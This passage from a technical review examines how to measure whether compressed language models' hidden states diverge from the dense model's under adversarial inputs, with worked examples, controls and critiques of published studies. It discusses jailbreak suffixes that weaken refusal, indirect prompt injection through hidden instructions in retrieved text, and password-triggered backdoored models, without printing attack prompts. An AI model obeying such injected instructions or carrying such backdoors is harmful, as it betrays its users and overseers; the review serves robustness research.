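| (−2, 2) | (2, 3) | (1, 0) | 1 |

If a classifier labels a text positive whenever the first number exceeds 2.5, the attack makes both models misclassify the text in every row, including the one where the gap vanishes. A gap can therefore shrink because the attack pushes both models toward the same wrong representation.

In the second row, the two shifts are equally long (3.16), yet the gap triples because they point in different directions. Measuring how far the attack moves each model separately is therefore not enough. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) measured this kind of shift in image networks with CKA, comparing the clean and adversarial states of the same network. The similarity was low in normally trained networks and high in networks trained to resist attacks. These results describe each network's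 own stability, but they don't show whether two networks move together.

Writing u for the mismatch s_C − s_D, the squared gap is

‖d(x′)‖² = ‖d(x)‖² + 2 d(x)·u + ‖u‖².

The gap shrinks only if u opposes the existing difference strongly enough for the middle term to outweigh the last. In the fourth row, u is (1, 1), but the two terms cancel and the gap stays at 1. Similarly, when x′ is an unrelated ordinary text, u can be large while the gap stays about the same, because one difference of typical size replaces another. A large mismatch is therefore no evidence that the gap has widened, so researchers should report both the mismatch and the gap.

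Dividing the difference by the length of the dense state can make it look as if the difference has changed when it hasn't. In the first row, the difference is the same before and after the attack, but the dense state shrinks from length 4.47 to 3.16, so the relative difference rises from 0.22 to 0.32. Dividing both differences by the dense state's length on the clean input avoids this.

For a student with the same width but different axes, the identity still holds after a rotation, as long as the researcher fits the rotation on clean texts and applies it unchanged to the adversarial ones. Refitting it on the adversarial texts could hide part of the mismatch.

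### Which model should the attack target?

*Robust Text Classification* (2023) distinguishes targeted evaluation, which attacks the model being tested, from static evaluation, which reuses adversarial texts that succeeded against other models. Comparing two models allows more options than these.

| Target of the attack | What the comparison describes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | An attacker who has only the published original | A gap may open just because the attack transfers poorly |
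| Compressed model | An attacker who has the copy in use | The same, in reverse |
| Each model separately | Accuracy under attack, with equal effort against both | The models read different texts, so the identity no longer applies |
| A third model | An attacker who has neither | The attack may barely move either model |

The choice can decide the result. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) trained two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. On ordinary images, the CKA between the two models' hidden states was 0.967. They then looked for altered images that left the first model's state almost unchanged. The CKA between the second model's states on the original and altered images was 0.605, and it fell to 0.085 when they also chose the alterations to move the second model's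 state as far as possible. In terms of the identity, s_D is close to zero and s_C is large. A compressed copy starts from the dense model's own weights, so such inputs should be harder to find, but high similarity on clean inputs doesn't rule them out.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, found that how harmful compression looks also depends on the attack in models that answer questions about images. Their form of compression discards most of the image tokens and leaves the weights unchanged, but the same comparison can be used when the weights are compressed. They counted a failure as specific to compression if both versions answered correctly before the attack and only the compressed version erred afterwards. On questions about which objects a picture contains, an attack that took no account of compression fooled the full version 38.65% of the time. With one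 compressor, it caused compression-specific failures in an average of 5.15% of cases. An attack designed to exploit compression fooled the full version only 4.96% of the time but caused such failures in 17.77% of cases.

Older studies of image networks differ on how well attacks transfer between a network and its compressed copy. A survey, *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), describes an experiment in which adversarial images transferred between the two, though slightly less well at stronger compression. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) found only limited transfer between full and pruned networks for perturbations designed to work on many images. In *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021), the original and compressed networks classified an average of only 18.6 out of 10,000 adversarial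 images of handwritten digits differently. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) found no significant difference between pruned networks and their originals under attacks built against a third model. Transfer evidently varies with the attack and the compression method, so each study has to measure it.

Quantization can also interfere with attacks that follow the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the error fastest. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) describes earlier work on networks with 1-bit weights, where quantization hid the useful gradient, making the networks look more robust than they were. The risk should be greatest when a scheme also rounds the values passed between layers, because a rounded value stays constant under small changes and then jumps. If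 only the weights are rounded, the output still varies smoothly with the token vectors. In either case, an attack that only queries the model, without using its gradient, is a useful check.

The best plan is to make one set of adversarial inputs against each model and run both sets through both models. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, did something similar with image classifiers, comparing each pair on images generated from one model and then on images generated from the other. Poor transfer alone would widen the gap between the two models' representations on both sets, so the comparison should also measure how far each model's representations move between clean and attacked inputs. If poor transfer is the whole explanation, the targeted model's representations should move further on each set. If compression has made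 the representations easier to move, the compressed model's should move further on its own set than the dense model's do on its own.

### Should failed attacks count?

Keeping only successful attacks biases the comparison because it selects inputs for their effect on one of the models. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) used product reviews that an attacker had altered until they fooled a classifier. The altered reviews therefore had a 100% success rate against that classifier, compared with 46.56% against a version that switches off some of its units at random. Some of this drop would be expected from the selection alone, even if the second version were no more robust.

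Including every attempt has the opposite drawback, because many attempts barely affect the model. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), the three least successful attack texts only slightly reduced the hidden states' alignment with the refusal direction, while the three most successful reduced it strongly. An average over all attempts combines these weak and strong effects.

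The main result should therefore cover all attack attempts, with a breakdown by outcome alongside it. Following Li and colleagues, a researcher can start with inputs that both models handle correctly, which for a chat model means harmful requests that both refuse. Each attack then fools neither model, only the dense one, only the compressed one, or both. The models' representations may not differ most where the outcomes differ. Klabunde and colleagues compared attack-resistant image classifiers using CKA and Procrustes, and found that hidden states were more similar on images where two classifiers disagreed than on images where they agreed.

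### Which hidden states should be compared?

#### Last token or average

Many attacks on chat models add text to the end of a request. If each token in the model draws only on itself and earlier tokens, the added text does not change the internal states of the request's tokens. For a 50-token request with 20 tokens added, 50 of the 70 states in an average over the prompt could not have changed, and an average over the request alone would show no effect.

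The last token's state avoids this. The model also predicts the first token of its reply from this state. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses it to study an attack on a small chat model.

The choice of which position to compare is less clear for word substitutions, because they can occur anywhere in the text. A BERT-style classifier lets every token attend to every other and often predicts the label from the first position, so that position is the natural choice. If the classifier averages its token representations before choosing a label, the researcher should compare those averages instead.

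#### One layer or the whole model

To separate a layer's own error from errors passed on by earlier layers, He and colleagues ran the dense model with only one layer replaced by its pruned counterpart and measured the change in that layer's output. They repeated this for every layer.

The results of swapping layers one at a time can't be added up. Suppose layers 10 and 11 each introduce an error of length 1. Even if layer 11 passes on the earlier error unchanged, the combined error may have any length from 0 to 2, depending on the errors' directions. Only a run of the whole compressed model gives the states it actually produces, so the gaps should be measured on that run. Swapping individual layers is useful afterwards to find where a gap begins.

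#### Prompt or reply

Once the models start generating text, they may produce different words, and then each processes a different text. He et al. found that the similarity between dense and pruned models was much higher at the first generated token than at later ones. To separate the effect of compression from that of different wording, Felicio had the dense model generate a continuation and then fed it to both models, a method known as teacher forcing. The four-cell comparison is simplest if it stops at the end of the prompt, but if the reply matters, both models should be given the same one.

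### Distance per input or CKA over the set?

A distance can be computed for each input, so a researcher can subtract each input's clean gap from its adversarial gap and look for outliers. CKA cannot be computed for a single input, as *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers* (2023) points out. That paper compared CKA on clean and attacked samples in very small batches, which is risky without debiasing because plain CKA is inflated when there are few inputs.

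CKA can also miss an important change, a shift common to all inputs, because centering removes it. Suppose that on every adversarial input, the attack moves the compressed model's state an extra (0, −2) relative to the dense model's, as in the second row of the example. CKA on the adversarial inputs would be the same as without this extra movement. Such a shift could easily occur in chat models, where one attack text may push many different requests away from the refusal direction.

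One remedy is to also compute CKA on the clean and adversarial inputs together. Centering no longer removes the extra movement, because it affects only half of the states. If the models share the same axes, the average of d(x′) − d(x) over all inputs directly measures the part of the movement that is common to all inputs.

### Controls

#### Random edits of equal size

Unusual text may widen the gap between the dense and compressed models even if it isn't adversarial. Arditi and colleagues controlled for this kind of effect by running each of 128 harmful requests three times: unedited, with the attack text attached, and with a random string of the same length attached. The model's activations stayed closely aligned with the refusal direction after the random string, but that alignment dropped sharply after the attack text. The researchers tested only one attack text on one model, but the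 same design can be used for any attack. For word substitutions, the control would replace the same number of words with randomly chosen near-synonyms.

If the average gap is 1.0 on clean inputs, 1.5 after random edits and 1.6 after the attack, then editing the text at all accounts for 0.5 of the increase and the attack's choice of edits accounts for only 0.1.

#### Weight noise matched to the compression error

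A second control tests whether compression in particular causes the effect or whether any same-sized change to the weights would. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, built several such controls from the rounding error E, which is the restored weights minus the originals. In the earlier five-weight quantization example, E is (0, 0.02, −0.02, −0.01, 0), which has length 0.03.

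- The mirror control subtracts E from the original weights instead of adding it, which gives −0.30, −0.09, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.45.
- The shuffled control adds the same five errors in random order.
- The Gaussian control adds random numbers from a bell curve, rescaled to the same length.
- The scaled controls add half of E or twice E, to check whether the effect grows with the error.

Kaya used these controls to study refusals, but they work equally well for hidden states. Several random draws are necessary, because single draws changed one model's compliance rate by anywhere from −7.3 to +6.5 percentage points.

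Weight changes of equal size may have different effects inside the model. Felicio also used Gaussian noise as a baseline for pruning and layer removal, and compared the methods relative to how far each moved the output probabilities. Here, one could adjust the noise until the noisy copy has the same clean gap as the compressed copy, then compare their adversarial gaps. A larger adversarial gap in the compressed copy would suggest an effect specific to compression.

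An 8-bit copy of the model is a useful control for instability in the replies. Kaya found that 8-bit quantization hardly changed the likelihood that three chat models gave to reference text, and caused no clear change in how often they produced harmful replies, but the verdict on individual replies still changed for 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts. A few changed verdicts are therefore not evidence of lost robustness.

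#### Two dense models from different seeds

The similarity between two dense models trained from different random seeds provides a baseline for a CKA or Procrustes score. Direct distances are unsuitable here because the two models have different axes. If the compressed copy is less similar to the dense model on adversarial inputs than a second seed is, compression has changed the representations more than retraining would. If the copy is more similar, that is weaker evidence that compression preserved the representations, because a copy that inherits the dense model's weights should pass this test easily. Training a large language model twice is rarely affordable. Repeating only the final stage of training is cheaper, but the two dense models will then be more alike, so the compressed copy will have to be more similar to the dense model to pass.

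#### Intervals over inputs

A bootstrap is the usual way to estimate the uncertainty in the average change in the gap. It draws as many inputs as the test contains, at random and with repeats, recomputes the average, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. All measurements on one input must stay together to keep the comparison paired. For CKA, drawing half of the inputs without repeats is better, because copies of an input match each other exactly in both models and raise the score.

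The number of independent units is often smaller than the number of measurements. Ten rewordings of one harmful request, for example, are not independent. Felicio tested 802 altered copies of models but based the intervals on the models or on the 54 pairings of a model with a body of text, because copies within a pairing share a source of error. Likewise, testing 1,000 prompts on one compressed model can give a precise result for that model but can't support a claim about pruning in general.

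A change in a gap is also harder to measure than the gap itself. Kaya applied the four-cell comparison to behavior by measuring how much 4-bit quantization changed compliance with reworded harmful questions, then subtracting the change for the plain wording. With 120 questions, the 95% interval for this difference in one model ran from −2.1 to +8.1 percentage points.

### A step-by-step procedure

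1. Before looking at any results, choose the layers, the token position, the similarity measures and the number of inputs. If the copy has fewer layers, decide which ones correspond.
2. Collect clean inputs that both models handle correctly, and note how many this rule excludes.
3. Attack every input twice, once against the dense model and once against the compressed model, with the same limits on edits and queries. Keep the failed attempts.
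4. Make a random edit of equal size for each adversarial input.
5. Run all the texts through both complete models and save the hidden states, using identical prompts and formatting.
6. If the models share the same axes, compute for each input the clean gap, the adversarial gap, the gap after the random edit, both shifts and their mismatch. Use the same denominator for every relative gap.
7. Compute debiased CKA and Procrustes for each condition on the same number of inputs, with a shuffled control. Repeat CKA on the clean and adversarial inputs together.
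8. Take the adversarial gap minus the clean gap as the total effect of the attack, and the adversarial gap minus the random-edit gap as the part specific to the attack. Report both for each attack target, with intervals over inputs.
9. Repeat the measurements with several noisy copies matched to the compression error and, if possible, with a second dense model.
10. Break the gaps down by which models the attack fooled, and report them next to clean accuracy and attack success rate.
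11. If the gap has widened, swap in the compressed layers one at a time to find out where the change begins.

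## How closely do compressed models match the dense model on ordinary inputs?

Published estimates of how closely compressed models match the dense model on ordinary inputs range from near-perfect agreement to almost none. They differ partly because of the compression itself, but at least as much because of what the researchers compared and which texts they gave the models.

### Six BERT models from before 2020

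Rai, Pal and Awekar (2024), in *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models*, compared BERT-large, which has 24 layers and 340 million weights, with five smaller BERTs. Their hidden states have between 128 and 1,024 numbers, so the researchers compared neighbors instead of distances. For each text they took the state at the first position, found the ten texts with the most similar states in each model, and divided the number of shared neighbors by the number of distinct neighbors in the two lists combined. If two models share five of their ten neighbors, the lists contain 15 distinct texts and the score is 5/15, or 0.33. (The neighbor overlap defined earlier would be 0.5.)

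They did this before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, in this case finding answers to questions in Wikipedia passages. The last column shows the same kind of score, applied to the questions each model got wrong.

| Compared with BERT-large | Layers | Neighbor score before fine-tuning | Neighbor score after | Overlap of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 0.36 | 0.088 | 0.53 |
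| DistilBERT | 6 | 0.37 | 0.076 | 0.41 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 0.34 | 0.073 | 0.42 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 0.27 | 0.071 | 0.32 |
| Tiny-BERT | 2 | 0.26 | 0.068 | 0.22 |

After fine-tuning, BERT-large and any smaller model shared only one or two of an input's ten nearest neighbors. The overlap stayed low when Rai and colleagues varied the number of neighbors. The models also identified largely different news questions as unlike their training data, with overlaps of 0.26 at most. Rai and colleagues concluded that a compressed model is not a miniature version of the large one.

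I̶t is doubtful that these numbers measure compression.

 

Google trained BERT-base and BERT-large separately and released them together, so BERT-base is not a copy of BERT-large. Rai and colleagues describe the other four models as students of "the original BERT", but none of them resembles BERT-large more than the smaller models resemble one another. Pairs of smaller models scored 0.29 to 0.40 before fine-tuning and 0.074 to 0.097 afterwards, equal to or slightly above the scores in the table.

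The study also lacks a baseline comparing two BERT-larges with different random seeds. Cosine-based neighbor scores are unaffected by the rotation and rescaling that *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes in such pairs, but two seeds may differ in other ways, and separate fine-tuning adds to the difference. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used CKA to compare four models before and after fine-tuning and found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where CKA fell to between 0.7 and 0.9. Rai and colleagues fine-tuned six models separately and compared their final states, so two fine-tuned BERT-larges might also have shared few neighbors.

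Comparing the models' states at the first position makes differences between them more likely. A BERT model usually finds an answer by scoring the tokens of the passage, and uses the first position only to signal that there is no answer. Fine-tuning therefore does little to make the models' first-position states alike.

Ding and colleagues found that similarity between BERTs trained from different seeds poorly predicted their results on stress tests, so even a proper two-seed baseline would be of little use for judging behavior.

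#### The attack results

Rai and colleagues fine-tuned the six models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then attacked them on 1,000 test reviews. The attack replaces the most influential words in a review with words from a second model, which was BERT-base for all six targets.

| Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 94.4% | 56.4% | 40% |
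| BERT-base | 91.3% | 22.0% | 76% |
| DistilBERT | 92.2% | 34.4% | 63% |
| BERT-medium | 90.7% | 31.4% | 65% |
| BERT-mini | 88.9% | 24.6% | 72% |
| Tiny-BERT | 85.1% | 11.0% | 87% |

BERT-base is the second-largest model, yet it lost more than three smaller models did, possibly because it was the only target attacked with its own suggestions. Among the other five, the loss rises steadily as the number of weights falls. That fits the idea that small models are easier to attack, but it doesn't show that compressing a model makes it easier to attack.

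The results also don't connect robustness to similarity. BERT-base had the highest neighbor score with BERT-large after fine-tuning, but the second-largest loss under attack. The two measurements come from different copies of the models, one set trained to answer questions and the other to classify reviews, and nobody recorded hidden states on the attacked reviews.

### Quantized models

Quantized copies of current models allow a cleaner comparison because they keep the dense model's axes. *DECK* (2026) ran 1,000 questions with their answers through Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once at 16 bits and once at 4 bits. The two versions' hidden states at the last token and last layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and 95% of the pairs scored at least 0.97. A simple classifier that predicts from the hidden state whether the answer is correct gave about the same results at both precisions.

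Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.98 are still √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2 lengths apart, so quantization moved the typical state by about a fifth of its length. Part of even this similarity may come from an offset that all the texts share.

The clean gap also depends on the layer and the quantization method. Zhang, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *CKA-Guided Modular Quantization*, quantized Llama-3-8B to 4 bits with several methods and computed CKA with the dense model layer by layer. No method was best in every layer. They then built a mixed model that used the method with the highest CKA in each layer. The mixed model's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 6.89 on Wikipedia text, compared with 7.32 for the best single method and 6.41 for the dense model. Small differences in CKA can evidently help in choosing a method for each layer.

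#### From 8 bits to 2

Rababah and colleagues quantized four models to 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 bits. They measured changes in the attention weights rather than in hidden states. Of the four attention matrices, the query and key matrices determine which tokens a token draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them. From 8 bits down to 5, the overall statistics of the weights hardly changed. At 3 bits, the divergence between the original and quantized distributions of weight values exceeded 5 for the query and key matrices but was close to zero for the value and output matrices.

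Accuracy fell clearly only at a lower bit width than this peak. On ARC, a set of school science questions, all four models scored within two points of their 4-bit accuracy at 3 bits. At 2 bits, accuracy dropped by about 2 to 8 points, even though the divergence of the query and key matrices was back down to about 0.75. A distribution of values doesn't show which weight changed, so it is a poor substitute for comparing hidden states.

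Rababah and colleagues also counted the questions that the dense and quantized models both answered correctly. For Mistral-7B on ARC, the share was 67.8% at 8 bits, 68.2% at 6, 68.0% at 4 and 65.3% at 2. The dense model's accuracy was 80.8% and the 6-bit model's was 71.0%, so at 6 bits about 15% of answers flipped, with 12.6% going from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right. Rababah and colleagues interpret the 68.2% as meaning that 31.8% of decisions flipped, but that remainder includes questions that both models got wrong.

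Even 15% probably overstates the effect of quantization. Mistral's accuracy fell by ten points at 8 bits and then stayed level down to 4, which is odd because rounding errors grow as the bit-width shrinks. The 8-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B agreed with the dense model barely more often than chance on a test with two options per question. Kaya, by contrast, found that 8-bit quantization hardly changed the likelihoods that three chat models gave to reference text. A difference in how the researchers scored the dense and quantized models could explain this discrepancy. If so, the trend across bit-widths is more reliable than any comparison with the dense model.

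#### Emotion concepts at 8 bits

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports a much larger internal change at 8 bits. Jeong had two chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, write stories about 20 emotions, and recorded a middle layer's state halfway through each story. Jeong then computed a vector for each emotion by averaging its states and subtracting the average for neutral stories. The cosine between two vectors measures how similarly the model represents those emotions. When Jeong ranked the 190 pairs of emotions by cosine, the rank correlation between the 16-bit and 8-bit versions was 0.215 for Mistral and 0.527 for Llama.

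Models from five different families had correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 with one another when given the same passages. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that an 8-bit copy resembles its original far less than unrelated models resemble each other.

That is hard to believe, and differences between the stories are a simpler explanation. Each version wrote its own stories, always choosing the most probable next token, so a single near-tie could lead the two versions to write different texts. This method also produces the same story each time a prompt is repeated, so the 50 stories per emotion, written from five templates, may include only a few distinct ones. Jeong did not repeat the 16-bit run with fresh stories to see how far the correlation falls without quantization. The paper also labels one condition 8-bit in the text and 16-bit in a figure caption. The two correlations are therefore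 weak evidence about quantization until somebody gives both versions the same stories.

### Features that perplexity does not track

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and people can often tell what kind of text a direction responds to. These directions are called features. In the version that Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, describe, the autoencoder computes

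z = σ(W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D z + b_D,

where x is here the hidden state, z lists the strength of every feature, σ is a simple nonlinear function and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero.

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) used autoencoders trained on two dense models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and kept the autoencoders fixed. Duan ran the same tokens through the dense and quantized versions of each model and correlated each feature's strength between the two. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9. As a check, Duan compared a dense model with itself, and every feature survived.

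| Bits per weight | Pythia: features surviving | Pythia: change in perplexity | Gemma: features surviving | Gemma: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | +1% | 99% | +3% |
| 7 | 86% | +2% | 81% | −6% |
| 6 | 62% | +15% | 51% | +4% |
| 5 | 38% | +71% | 28% | +18% |
| 4 | 15% | +371% | 12% | +46% |

At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text better than the dense model did, even though 19% of its features had fallen below the threshold. But the dense Gemma's perplexity was 459, or 46 when Duan gave it more context. Rababah and colleagues tested dense models with 3 to 8 billion weights on similar text and measured perplexities between 5 and 9. Because the dense Gemma did so poorly, the improvement may reflect the test more than the model. In Pythia, perplexity and feature survival worsened together.

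The survival rates also depend on the correlation threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, the rate is 80% with a threshold of 0.8 and 44% with 0.95. Most features that failed at 6 bits were degraded but not lost, and in Gemma none of them fell below a correlation of 0.5.

The 4-bit row is a poor guide to the 4-bit models people use, because Duan used plain round-to-nearest quantization, with one scale for each output of a matrix instead of one for each small group of weights. Zhang and colleagues used more refined methods, and their 4-bit copies of Llama-3-8B had perplexities 14% to 37% above the dense model's.

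The failures are fairly predictable. In Gemma, 5% of the features in the lowest quarter by peak strength survived at 6 bits, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Pruning damaged much the same features as rounding. Duan pruned the smallest 16% to 18% of the weights, which raised perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding did. Of the features that failed under either method, 86% in Pythia and 79% in Gemma failed under both. If the failures were unrelated, these figures would be about 24% and 37%.

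### Pruned models

Gupte and colleagues asked whether an autoencoder trained on the dense model still works after pruning. They removed half of Gemma-2-2B's weights with Wanda and compared the old autoencoder with one trained on the pruned model. In the residual stream at layer 12, the old autoencoder explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%. The difference was larger for the MLP output, where the old one explained 63.1% and the new one 75.0%.

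So the dictionary still describes the pruned model's states, but a given text may not activate the same features as it did before pruning. If pruning made legal texts activate the cooking feature and recipes activate the legal one, the dictionary could reconstruct the states just as well.

In a more extreme case, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of Gemma 3 1B. Its perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, so it could no longer predict text. An autoencoder trained on the dense model still reconstructed the pruned model's states closely, leaving 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning. A few directions with very high variance could produce this result, just as they can keep CKA high.

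They also trained new autoencoders on the dense and pruned models and counted the features whose directions matched. With 30% of the weights removed from Gemma 3, 67% of the features matched under Wanda and 52% under magnitude pruning. Yet the Wanda copy predicted text worse, with a perplexity of 822 compared with 333 for the magnitude-pruned copy. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, Wanda kept more matching features and also predicted text better.

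These match rates may be too high. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random seeds matched on only 1% to 4% of their features, which Borobia and colleagues treat as a floor that their results far exceed. But they used a single reference seed to compare dense and pruned models. If both autoencoders started from the same random directions, some features may match because training changed them little. That could also help explain why rare features matched far more often than common ones (76% versus 15% under magnitude pruning), since rarely active features receive few updates. It can't be the whole explanation, because Duan's fixed autoencoders also showed more damage to features that are often active.

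Borobia and colleagues then tested whether the matching features matter more to the model by switching off one feature at a time and measuring the change in the output. The average effect differed by at most 1.2% between the best-matching and worst-matching features. However, the procedure replaced the real hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which left over a third of the variance unexplained. If they compared the result with the unmodified model's output, as their description suggests, the reconstruction error could easily have obscured the effect of a single feature.

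### Why the results differ so much

A cosine of 0.98 and the loss of most features can both be true of the same model. Suppose a feature's strength varies across texts by a typical amount s, and compression adds an unrelated error of typical size e. The correlation between the old and new strengths is then

s / √(s² + e²).

| Feature's variation relative to the error | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.98 |
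| 2 times | 0.89 |
| Equal | 0.71 |
| Half | 0.45 |

A feature must vary about 2.1 times as much as the error to pass Duan's threshold of 0.9, and Duan found that only strong features pass. Cosine and CKA depend mostly on the strong directions, so they can stay near 1 even when many weak features are lost. This may also explain why hidden states can look stable under pruning, as He and colleagues found, while the output changes considerably.

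The measured similarity also depends on the token position. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* removed half the layers of Llama-3-8B and used CKA to find which layer of the dense model was most similar to the pruned model's last layer. The best match was layer 24 of 32 when the states were averaged over the text, but layer 9 at the token from which the model chooses its answer. Averaging can therefore make the pruned model seem closer to finishing its computation than the state that determines the answer suggests.

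A clean gap from one study therefore can't serve as the baseline for another. The size of the clean gap also limits how much extra damage an attack test can detect. At 8 bits, where 99% of features survive on ordinary text, even modest extra damage would be visible. But an attack on Duan's 4-bit Gemma can lower the survival rate by at most 12 points, because only 12% of features survive on ordinary text.

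## Does the gap widen when the input is adversarial?

Only one study of a language model, a 2023 paper on BERT, appears to have measured the distance between dense and compressed hidden states on both clean and adversarial inputs, and its measurements may rest on a single pair of sentences. In most layers, a conventionally pruned copy was further from the dense model on the adversarial input than on the clean one. A copy pruned to imitate the dense model layer by layer was closer to it in the last few layers. There is much better evidence on how an attack shifts the hidden states of a dense model, and a compressed copy would have to reproduce that shift.

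### How an attack changes the dense model's hidden states

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) studied six chat models with 3.8 to 70 billion weights. Each input combined a user's request with a retrieved text. In the attacked inputs, the text also contained a hidden instruction to do something else (indirect prompt injection). The researchers recorded the last token's hidden state at several layers, which gave one point per input at each layer. They then compared the cloud of points from clean inputs with the cloud from attacked inputs.

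They described the shape of each cloud with persistent homology. This method connects every pair of points closer together than some distance ε and tracks what happens as ε grows from zero. The points start out separate and then merge into clusters, and the distances at which they merge show how spread out the cloud is. Sometimes the connections also form a loop around an empty region, and the loop disappears when ε is large enough for connections to fill the region.

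The four states used earlier to explain CKA, (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), are the corners of a rectangle. At ε = 2, the two points on each short side join. At ε = 6, the two pairs join and enclose a short-lived loop, which fills in at ε = 6.32, the length of the diagonal. The merging distances are 2, 2 and 6, which average 3.33.

For every layer, Fay and colleagues drew 64 random samples of 4,096 clean states and 64 samples of attacked states. In all six models, the attacked states merged at larger distances. Attacked samples also usually had fewer loops, which formed later and lasted longer. The table shows how many more loops the clean samples had, on average, for three of the models.

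| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 119 | 155 | 154 | 166 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 87 | 80 | 18 | 80 | 192 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 4 | 59 | 49 | 117 | −136 |

The pattern reverses in the last layer of Phi-3, and the number of loops changes in no consistent direction in LLaMA-3 70B, the largest model. Fay and colleagues call the overall pattern topological compression, although the cloud of points becomes more spread out. The term is unrelated to model compression.

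A simple classifier using only these shape statistics distinguished clean samples from attacked ones with 100% accuracy in every model. This accuracy is less impressive because the classifier used whole samples of 4,096 states. The samples must also overlap heavily, since 64 samples of that size contain 262,144 states and the data set has only about 62,000 inputs. The difference is still real, since linear classifiers applied to one hidden state of Mistral 7B at a time were at least 99.5% accurate from layer 8 onwards.

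It is less certain that the attack itself causes the whole difference. Fay and colleagues randomly split the clean inputs in half, did the same with the attacked inputs, and found almost no difference between the halves of each set, which rules out sampling noise. But a hidden instruction also makes the text longer and changes its subject, and measuring how much that contributes would require testing a harmless insertion of the same length.

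In a second kind of attack, they trained two models to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. LLaMA-3 8B mostly showed the same pattern as before. In Mistral 7B, the loops formed later in the attacked condition up to layer 8, but earlier from layer 16 onwards. This attack changes the model's weights, so the results are weaker evidence about adversarial inputs, but they suggest the pattern isn't universal.

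#### What this implies for the gap

None of the six models was a compressed copy, so these results describe only the dense model's shift. They still affect how to measure the gap. In the last layer of Mistral 7B, loops formed at distances 14.7 larger on average in the attacked samples. Unlike CKA and the Procrustes angle, the direct distance between two models grows when all their hidden states get larger, so a larger distance on attacked inputs may only reflect hidden states that are more spread out.

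The shift also depends on how the model responds. Fay and colleagues took each state's 30 nearest neighbors and measured whether they varied mainly in one direction or in many. In the middle layers, the neighborhoods of attacks that the model obeyed or ignored typically varied in more directions than those of clean inputs, while those of attacks it refused varied in fewer. If a compressed copy obeys an instruction that the dense model refuses, some of the gap between them may reflect their different responses.

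For each input, Fay and colleagues plotted every number in one layer's hidden state against the number in the same position in the next layer, and measured the total lifetime of the loops in the plot. In Mistral 7B, clean inputs had more complex plots in early layers and attacked inputs had more complex plots in later ones, and the two diverged from about layer 12. The layers where this measure varied most across all inputs also tended to be those where clean and attacked inputs differed most (rank correlation 0.78). A researcher could therefore use this variation to find promising layers to compare without knowing which inputs were attacked.

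### Pruning a classifier to imitate its dense original

In *Towards Robust Pruning*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that a pruned model's robustness is proportional to the pre-trained knowledge it retains. During pre-training, BERT learns to represent words with similar meanings in similar ways. If pruning destroyed this knowledge, the classifier would no longer connect a near-synonym to the word it replaced. It would have to rely on the particular words it had learned to associate with each label, which would explain why pruned classifiers fail under word substitution. Li and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the dense model's hidden states as closely as possible.

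A compressed copy of a fragile model would also be fragile, so they first made the dense model more robust. They trained BERT on the task with ten settings, half of which included adversarial training (training on inputs altered to increase the error). They ranked the models by accuracy under attack and averaged the weights of those that improved the result. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, this raised accuracy under attack from 12.7% to 30.4%.

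#### How the method works

The method prunes one layer at a time and, within each layer, one weight at a time. Let X be the layer's inputs on a small set of calibration sentences, with one row per token, and let H = X′X. This is the Hessian matrix, up to a constant factor, and it describes how the layer's error responds to changes in its weights. Deleting weight w_p, with the best possible adjustment of the remaining weights, raises the squared error in proportion to

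w_p² / [H⁻¹]_pp.

The method deletes the weight with the lowest value, adjusts the others, and repeats this until it has removed enough weights.

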